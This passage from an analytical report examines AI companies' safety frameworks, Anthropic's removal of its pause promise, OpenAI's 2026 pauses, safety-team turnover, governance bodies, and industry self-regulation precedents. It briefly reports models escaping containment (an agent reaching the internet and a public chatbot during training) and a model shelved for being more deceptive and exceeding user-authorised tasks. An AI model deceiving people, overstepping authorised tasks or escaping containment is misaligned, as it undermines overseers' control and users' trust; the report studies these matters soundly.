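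The four revisions since then have strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete Risk Report. Anthropic then restricted it to a group of at least 200 employees and gave staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the restriction to the sensitivity of some of the material and to the company's growth.

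Anthropic has a good record so far on the smaller promises in its Roadmap. It met two goals by early April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists another as complete on October 6, almost three months early. For that goal, Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared its results with what outside testers had found in the company's biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic graded itself, and the goal didn't require it to hold back a product, so these successes are weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise that meant losing a lead over competitors.

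### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that a company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

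Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, a result that neither proved the danger nor ruled it out. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the trials finished. The American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and the think tank RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

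Anthropic could have kept the old promise and quietly defined the higher safety levels so that it would always meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Critics should give it some credit for removing the promise openly, because weakening the definitions would have attracted far less attention.

The argument about competitors is harder to assess because it depends on Anthropic being more responsible than the companies that would overtake it, and each of those companies can claim the same about itself. If every company refuses to stop alone, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer a general halt. A unilateral promise was supposed to help solve this problem. Anthropic can answer that it made such a promise in 2023, and that other companies copied the framework without stopping the race.

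Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its old commitments, but he concluded that the company "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if the company with the strongest reputation for safety couldn't.

Dario Amodei has unintentionally provided some evidence that people rely on such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which he says become much more interested in the practice as a result. In the model's terms, Anthropic benefits greatly from being trusted, but an employee who rejected other offers because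 of the pause promise can't easily reverse that choice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cautions that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to exaggerate how much they admire its practices. Nobody has published figures on how many joined because of the pause promise.

Karnofsky is right in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and the board approved the new version under the policy's own procedure. But people who trusted Anthropic still have a fair complaint. GovAI thought the company had given the impression that the promise was binding and had failed to correct that impression, and someone who heard about the promise from an admirer of the company was unlikely to know about a footnote.

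GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They saw three choices for a company that could not get its safeguards ready in time:

- It could keep the promise and really stop, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little danger.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and be more open about the risks.

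They preferred the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still thought the change made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that others would use it as an excuse. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

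GovAI's list omits the option of a time-limited pause. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period, say three months, whenever its safeguards were not ready. A fixed pause would have cost much less than an open-ended halt and given outsiders something definite to check.

The dispute returned in November, as Anthropic prepared to go public. The Next Web reported that Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the statement, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed it. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving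 AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause.

Some of the signers want AI to advance faster, so they presumably objected more to inconsistency than to speed. The statement shows that openly amending a promise can still hurt a company's reputation nine months later, although Anthropic was still able to sell its shares at $83 each.

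### Promises that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have safeguards that depend partly on what others do. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched a dangerous one already available might never reach that level.

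| Framework | What the rival does | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe. | It may loosen its restrictions. |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. | It may lower its safeguards, and should press for regulation. |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protections. | It may decide not to adopt them either. |
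| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. | It may lower its safeguards if this adds little risk, but must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model. | It must delay its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead. |
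| Anthropic, 2026 | Every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained. | It must match their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary. |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay. |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had in 2024, because it applies only after a rival has released its system. OpenAI also has to announce the change, which makes a challenge more likely. But its promise to stay more protective than the rival still allows a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a careless rival's rated 4, OpenAI could in principle go down to 5. A third company might then cite OpenAI to justify weakening its own safeguards.

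The automated research threshold soon tested Anthropic's newer clauses. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's wording through successive versions of its prospectus. In the first amended version, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the next, on November 10, it said that it had. In a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the prospectus was about the expected course of Anthropic's research and the safety document was about a single model.

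The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. If Anthropic were about to build such a model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same, it would have to delay until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained. But Amodei has said that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find that evidence. The clause about careful rivals requires strong evidence about every one of them. The clauses that require a delay therefore probably don't apply to the situation that worries people most, a close race between companies that know little about each other's safeguards.

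The old policy defined its higher research threshold by roughly the same doubling of progress as the November announcement, and it implied a pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to pursue goals from its Roadmap and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic openly amended the policy in February, removing the promise before it could conflict with the company's plans.

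OpenAI has complained about the same lack of information. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they increasingly make major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They proposed shared thresholds, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one.

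This would make conditional promises easier to keep, because companies could see when a rival had reached a dangerous level. But perplexity may not be a good enough measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published for itself, because they come from the company's internal code.

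### What caution cost OpenAI

Both companies accepted delays for safety in 2026, which is hard to explain on a purely cynical view. The controls OpenAI introduced in August caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI then paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but did not quantify it. When training resumed, OpenAI gave its frontier models no live internet access.

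During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the finished model seems to have set the company back only about a month.

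The Preparedness Framework doesn't clearly explain this decision. It has no threshold for deception, although poor alignment results could have counted against a release under its rule about misbehaviour by models with High hacking ability. But OpenAI said publicly that GPT-6.1 Astra failed "our safety standards", which could mean the framework, newer internal rules, or both.

Ordinary product judgement would also explain it. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want one that lies about what it did or goes beyond its instructions. A carmaker that finds a brake fault will postpone the launch whether or not it has published a safety framework. OpenAI had extra reason to be careful in September, because another public failure so soon after the Hugging Face attack could have driven away customers and strengthened its opponents in court.

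The September pause is stronger evidence because customers never see a training run, so OpenAI couldn't have been improving a product they were about to buy. However, lawsuits and regulators can make an escape expensive even when no customer is involved, so fear of another incident is enough to explain the pause. The framework may also have influenced the decision. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had declared its safeguards for Astra good enough, and a new containment failure was a reason to doubt the company's controls in general. But Altman and Brockman presented the pause as an example of safety work and did not say that a rule had required it.

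Altman had already played down the older frameworks that month. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said they had served their purpose but focused on releasing finished models, and that companies needed new tools for safe development, such as safety cases before major training runs. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This suggests that OpenAI's leadership attributed its caution more to newer rules and its own judgement than to the Preparedness Framework. The August restrictions on Astra remain the better evidence of the framework's influence, because OpenAI tied them to a published threshold.

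### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and would extend the training delay if it was still dissatisfied in January.

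A six-week delay is long for a company whose American rivals may be only a few months behind. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would have given up half of it. The RSP apparently didn't require the delay. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its specific rules don't cover, which leaves the choice to the company.

Anthropic delayed its model after deleting the promise, which counts against the theory that only a binding promise can make a company stop. The delay also counts against Karnofsky's belief that no leading AI company would hold itself back significantly, though he was talking about delays that might last years. Amodei's sincere concern may explain the decision. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that work on the risks could catch up. Anthropic may also have wanted to protect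 its reputation. The announcement came less than two weeks after the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and Amodei had asked legislators in the same essay to impose similar restraints on everyone.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their original price the week before, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading proves very little, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish every delay.

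Anthropic's other new restraint was much smaller. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set the initial wait at 60 to 90 days. The gap may roughly reflect how much less caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day waiting period Anthropic offers to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and some far more dangerous level of ability, so the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, so the company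 may lengthen it, but has not promised to.

Commercial pressure has already weakened one of the promises made in September. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but says the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". Full access turned out to be expensive and annoying for companies with valuable trade secrets.

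Amodei's November essay keeps a version of the old pause promise. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. The promise also has no threshold or deadline, and Amodei can revise it without asking Anthropic's board.

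## What happens when the people behind a framework leave?

Amodei's promise to stop will last only as long as he believes in it and runs the company. A written framework ought to last longer, since a new chief executive inherits the text. But a successor can keep the text while cutting the staff and computing power assigned to it, or keep all three and interpret the text less strictly.

### Offices and attachments

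Weber thought charismatic authority could not last long in its pure form. A leader's followers want to keep their community and their livelihoods. When the leader dies or leaves, they have to find a successor and turn disciples into officials with salaries and defined duties. Weber called this routinisation. The leader may name an heir, the staff may choose one, or people may come to revere the office itself. A Catholic priest's sacraments, for example, are valid whatever his personal failings.

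Routinisation has worked in an AI company if an engineer who used to delay launches because the founder cared about safety now delays them because the Responsible Scaling Officer, whoever that is, has refused approval. On Weber's account, a framework will therefore outlast the people who wrote it if their powers belong to offices and the company keeps those offices filled. His account also implies that the text is less secure than it looks while a revered founder is still around, because such a leader can answer any written rule with "but I say unto you", as Weber put it.

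In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the American sociologist Philip Selznick described an organisation as a tool, which people drop when a better one comes along. It becomes an institution when they "infuse with value" the way it works, beyond what the task requires. He judged this by how readily they would give it up. If engineers see dangerous-capability tests as part of what makes the company worth working for, a new boss who cancels the tests will meet resistance even if everyone who wrote the framework has left. The same attachment can also lead engineers to defend a useless test.

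Selznick thought that leaders had to protect values that weren't yet secure, partly by entrusting them to a group independent enough to resist everyday pressures. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes what happened without such protection at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal development agency. The agency gave local farming interests a role in its programmes to win their support, and those interests then changed its policies. By his account, a safety practice will survive its sponsors if it has already spread through hiring, training and promotion. If a successor merges the safety team into a larger department before then, the department's other goals will probably take priority.

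### OpenAI before and after its framework

OpenAI went through a leadership crisis a month before it introduced its safety framework. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

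It isn't clear that charisma beat legal authority here. Many employees admired Altman, but they were also about to get the chance to sell their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The board also never explained its decision in detail, and Tyler's research suggests that people resist decisions when they aren't given reasons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, gave the new directors the power to reverse launch decisions, although their predecessors had just learned that staff might not respect an even stronger power.

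In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the promised computing power.

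If Fortune was right, the pledge was failing before its sponsors left, because the team was short of computing power even while a co-founder of the company was leading it. Leike said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", so the shortage may have helped drive the leaders out. The pledge was also weaker than it sounded. It covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's total grew fivefold, the pledge would amount to 4 percent of it. OpenAI set no public schedule for delivering the computing power.

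In August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI, resigned in October, and OpenAI split up his team too. It also split up a Mission Alignment unit in early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

### Four changes at the top of Preparedness

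The Preparedness team was closer to the framework than any of these, because its job was to test models for catastrophic risks. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set it up in late 2023. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning and called this a "bigger role", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his influence was personal, and Weber would expect that kind of influence to end when the person leaves.

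Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and helped prepare the framework's second version. He stepped down around March 2025 to become, in his words, an intern on a health-care team. OpenAI published the new version the day after he announced the move. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in dangerous fields.

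OpenAI then went about ten months without announcing a new head. Rogelberg (2025) reported on the search that December in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. In February 2026, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, whom Altman called "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro held the post for less than six months.

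The last change was part of a wider reorganisation. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Amelia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him. In a memo to staff quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

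In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and reassigned the team's subjects, such as biology and hacking, to senior people in existing teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had called this part of a "streamlining process" before selling shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for each subject all reported to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. Adnkronos reported that Scandinaro would stay at OpenAI and focus on AI that improves itself.

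OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on more than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI does not dispute that responsibilities were divided by subject, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether specialists who report to the head of safety are still a team. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so part of what the Financial Times reported may have happened more than a year before its report.

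Selznick would have worried about the merger. A separate team can insist on a test that delays a launch, whereas a safety specialist inside a research department depends on managers who also want the model finished. Chen could answer that a separate team often hears about a model too late, and the Hugging Face attack did happen during testing, before the usual release checks. Who is right depends on whether OpenAI's researchers already care enough about the tests to defend them. Executives set aside warnings from two employees that year, and those employees would probably say that the company as a whole did not care enough.

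The framework's procedures worked surprisingly well without a head of preparedness. Within about a week of the reported disbanding, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and restricted work on the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was following the approach it took in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI had no announced head of preparedness in the summer of 2025 either. So two of the clearest uses of the framework came when the post was vacant or had just lost its holder. This supports Weber's idea that procedures and offices can take over from individuals, although a week is far too short to show the slow drift that Selznick described.

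OpenAI's rewrite of the framework, announced that August, may be the bigger test. The Free Press Journal notes that much of the existing document dates from 2023. Mądry and Candela had by then moved to other work, and David Robinson, who led the drafting of version 2, left that autumn. New authors can read the old rules but may not know which dangers or arguments led to each one. A former employee told Obsolete that, even inside the company, they "could never really tell what we had promised".

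### Anthropic's founders stayed, but the promise didn't

Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause while all seven of its founders were still at the company. Its first Responsible Scaling Officer was Sam McCandlish, a founder. Another founder, Jared Kaplan, succeeded him in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A handover between founders is only weak evidence that the office would survive their departure.

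Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, but thezvi points out that he had not worked there when the company adopted it. Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea behind such policies, and he needed the board's approval to change this one, although the rewrite could look like a newcomer cancelling other people's promise.

Long before the rewrite, people disagreed about what the old promise meant. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told thezvi's readers that Anthropic employees had said to him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Habryka recalls that Karnofsky had always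 described a weaker commitment. If that is right, staff read the policy in at least two ways from the start, and the weaker reading prevailed once the leadership backed it.

GovAI notes that the procedural commitments in Anthropic's original policy, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, stayed in every version up to 2.2, and Anthropic kept the post after the 2026 rewrite. The officer can still approve or refuse launches, but no longer has a general rule that calls for a pause. Weber's account explains how an office can survive in this way, but it does not guarantee that the office will keep serving its original purpose.

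By Selznick's test, Anthropic's leaders treated the pause clause as a tool, because they gave it up when they decided it no longer worked. They seem more attached to caution itself. They promised to keep their protections against biological weapons whatever their rivals did, and in November they delayed a training run when no rule required it. Someone can value caution and still think the clause was a clumsy way to achieve it. However, people outside the company have to guess how much its leaders value caution, whereas they can read a clause for themselves.

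Meta changed direction more abruptly. It published its framework in February 2025, when its strategy was to let anyone download its best models. That summer, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about AI takeover, announced his departure in November. The new strategy changed what the framework had to do, even where its wording stayed the same, because a company can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

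### A rotating chair and an outside condition

OpenAI has tried to make its Safety Advisory Group less dependent on any one person by giving its leaders one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that rotation balances "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for about two months when version 2 of the company's framework came out.

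Rotation should help the group survive a resignation, but it also gives each chair little time to build the standing needed to confront executives, who choose the next chair. OpenAI relies on the group to judge whether models have crossed a threshold, which gives it a clear record of use. But the leadership can reject its advice on safeguards. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to abolish that power in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

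The Safety and Security Committee ranks higher and has more legal protection. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. By September, Altman had left it and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. According to Obsolete, only two of the five senior employees among its first members still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025.

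The committee's strongest powers come from a deal with two states. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, not to object. They set these conditions, among others:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
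- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can order safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

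Neither Altman nor a successor can remove these conditions by editing the Preparedness Framework, so they are much more durable than anything in it.

There is no public record of the committee stopping a release. OpenAI's executives described the 2026 pauses as the company's decisions, and in November OpenAI wrote only that the committee "may" oversee decisions about moving a model to the next stage. A veto can have an effect without being used, because managers may drop a plan they expect the committee to reject. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, if at all.

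The committee is also less independent than it appears. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so much depended on Kolter. The explicit power to stop a model applies to its release, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model in testing. Enforcement depends on individuals too, since voters elect both attorneys general and a successor may have other priorities. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under consumer-protection and nuisance law, so the case may never test the conditions he had agreed to a year earlier.

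### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main protection against a change of leadership is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually a majority of three.

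The Trust used this power slowly. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to consult the Trust on amendments and, since April 2026, to brief it regularly. Nobody has publicly reported the Trust removing a director or blocking a launch.

The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though it can replace the directors who could. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests this might not be enough. If Anthropic's staff sided with a dismissed chief executive, the new directors would have the same problem OpenAI's board had then.

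The Trust's membership has changed more than its powers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was among the first trustees but left within a year. Later appointments include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law and international affairs Anthropic emphasised, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Both are distinguished, but neither has spent his career studying how an AI system might deceive its testers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could reply that they can hire technical advisers and request outside reviews.

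For now, Anthropic's founders can probably get the decisions they want. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The prospectus justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In Weber's terms, this is a claim about the personal gifts of particular leaders, made in a legal document.

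The prospectus also provides for routinisation. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The Trust would then be the strongest force in the company.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has changed its chief executive since publishing a framework, so nobody knows whether a new one would feel bound by it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors. By the time the Trust has the most power over the Responsible Scaling Policy, it may have no members who were there when Anthropic wrote the policy.

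## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, so no one yet knows how they will hold up over decades. Other industries have policed themselves for much longer, often because a disaster had frightened the public, and researchers have checked whether self-regulation changed how companies behaved. It did in some cases but not others, for reasons that look similar across industries.

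### Policies for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) why an organisation might adopt a policy and then carry on as before. Investors, officials and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments and procedures. Having them makes it easier to raise money and avoid criticism, whether or not they help with the work. If following a procedure strictly would interfere with the work, managers have a reason to keep the procedure separate from it, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

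In a decoupled organisation, managers state goals vaguely, leave daily decisions to professionals, and avoid inspecting the results closely, because an inspection might reveal that the policy does nothing. A school might check every teacher's certificate but rarely look at what pupils learn. This can happen without anyone lying, and Meyer and Rowan thought people in such organisations usually trust each other's good faith and try hard to make things turn out well. A safety researcher at a decoupled AI company could believe in the framework and do excellent work that never affects a launch date.

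The theory fits best where outsiders can't judge the results, and preventing catastrophes is an extreme case. A company that narrowly prevented an epidemic looks just like a company that was never going to cause one. But complete decoupling doesn't match the record of AI frameworks very well, since Anthropic's jailbreak filters and OpenAI's Control Room both changed engineers' daily work.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a less obvious gap, in which a company carries out its policy faithfully but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. The gap in OpenAI's framework before the Hugging Face attack was more of this kind.

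Ethics codes are a good place to look for decoupling because most large companies have one. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies in "The Effectiveness of Business Codes" (2008). About 35 percent found that codes worked, 16 percent found a weak relationship, 33 percent found none, and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that a code could make things worse. The studies disagreed partly because researchers defined and measured codes differently. Counting studies is also crude, since a small survey counts as much as a large one.

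In "Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels" (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño statistically combined the results of three decades of research. Once they accounted for other features of the organisation, having an ethics code made no detectable difference to whether people made unethical choices, but enforcing one did. Much of the data came from people reporting their own conduct or intentions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if safety frameworks work the same way as ethics codes, publishing one accomplishes little by itself.

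### The chemical industry's code

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and according to industry polls, most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Favourable opinion fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

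The Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Companies had to work on reducing waste, for example, but each decided by how much. Every year they assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It hadn't expelled anyone when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

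King and Lenox studied about 1,500 American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They used the reports of toxic releases that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory on how far its emissions were above or below that level.

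In King and Lenox's main analysis, the programme's members improved more slowly than other firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for every fixed difference between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Before 1990, the association's members and other firms had reduced their emissions at about the same rate. From 1990 on, non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2.

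The code probably wasn't the reason the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only the comparison with non-members shows this. The association could truthfully have described the drop as great progress since it adopted the code. Nobody can make a similar comparison for AI frameworks, because nearly all the leading developers have one and no agency collects the equivalent of emissions reports.

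The study's models explain less than 7 percent of the overall variation in firms' improvement, and members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. Responsible Care also covered matters such as emergency planning, which emissions data don't capture. King and Lenox suggest the code may even have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

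King and Lenox also found that large, well-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than others of their type. A dirtier firm might join to learn from cleaner ones, or because membership made it hard for outsiders to tell it apart from them, which King and Lenox compare to a "smoke screen". A safety framework could hide differences between developers in the same way if customers only check whether a developer has one.

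### How nuclear inspectors got executives to listen

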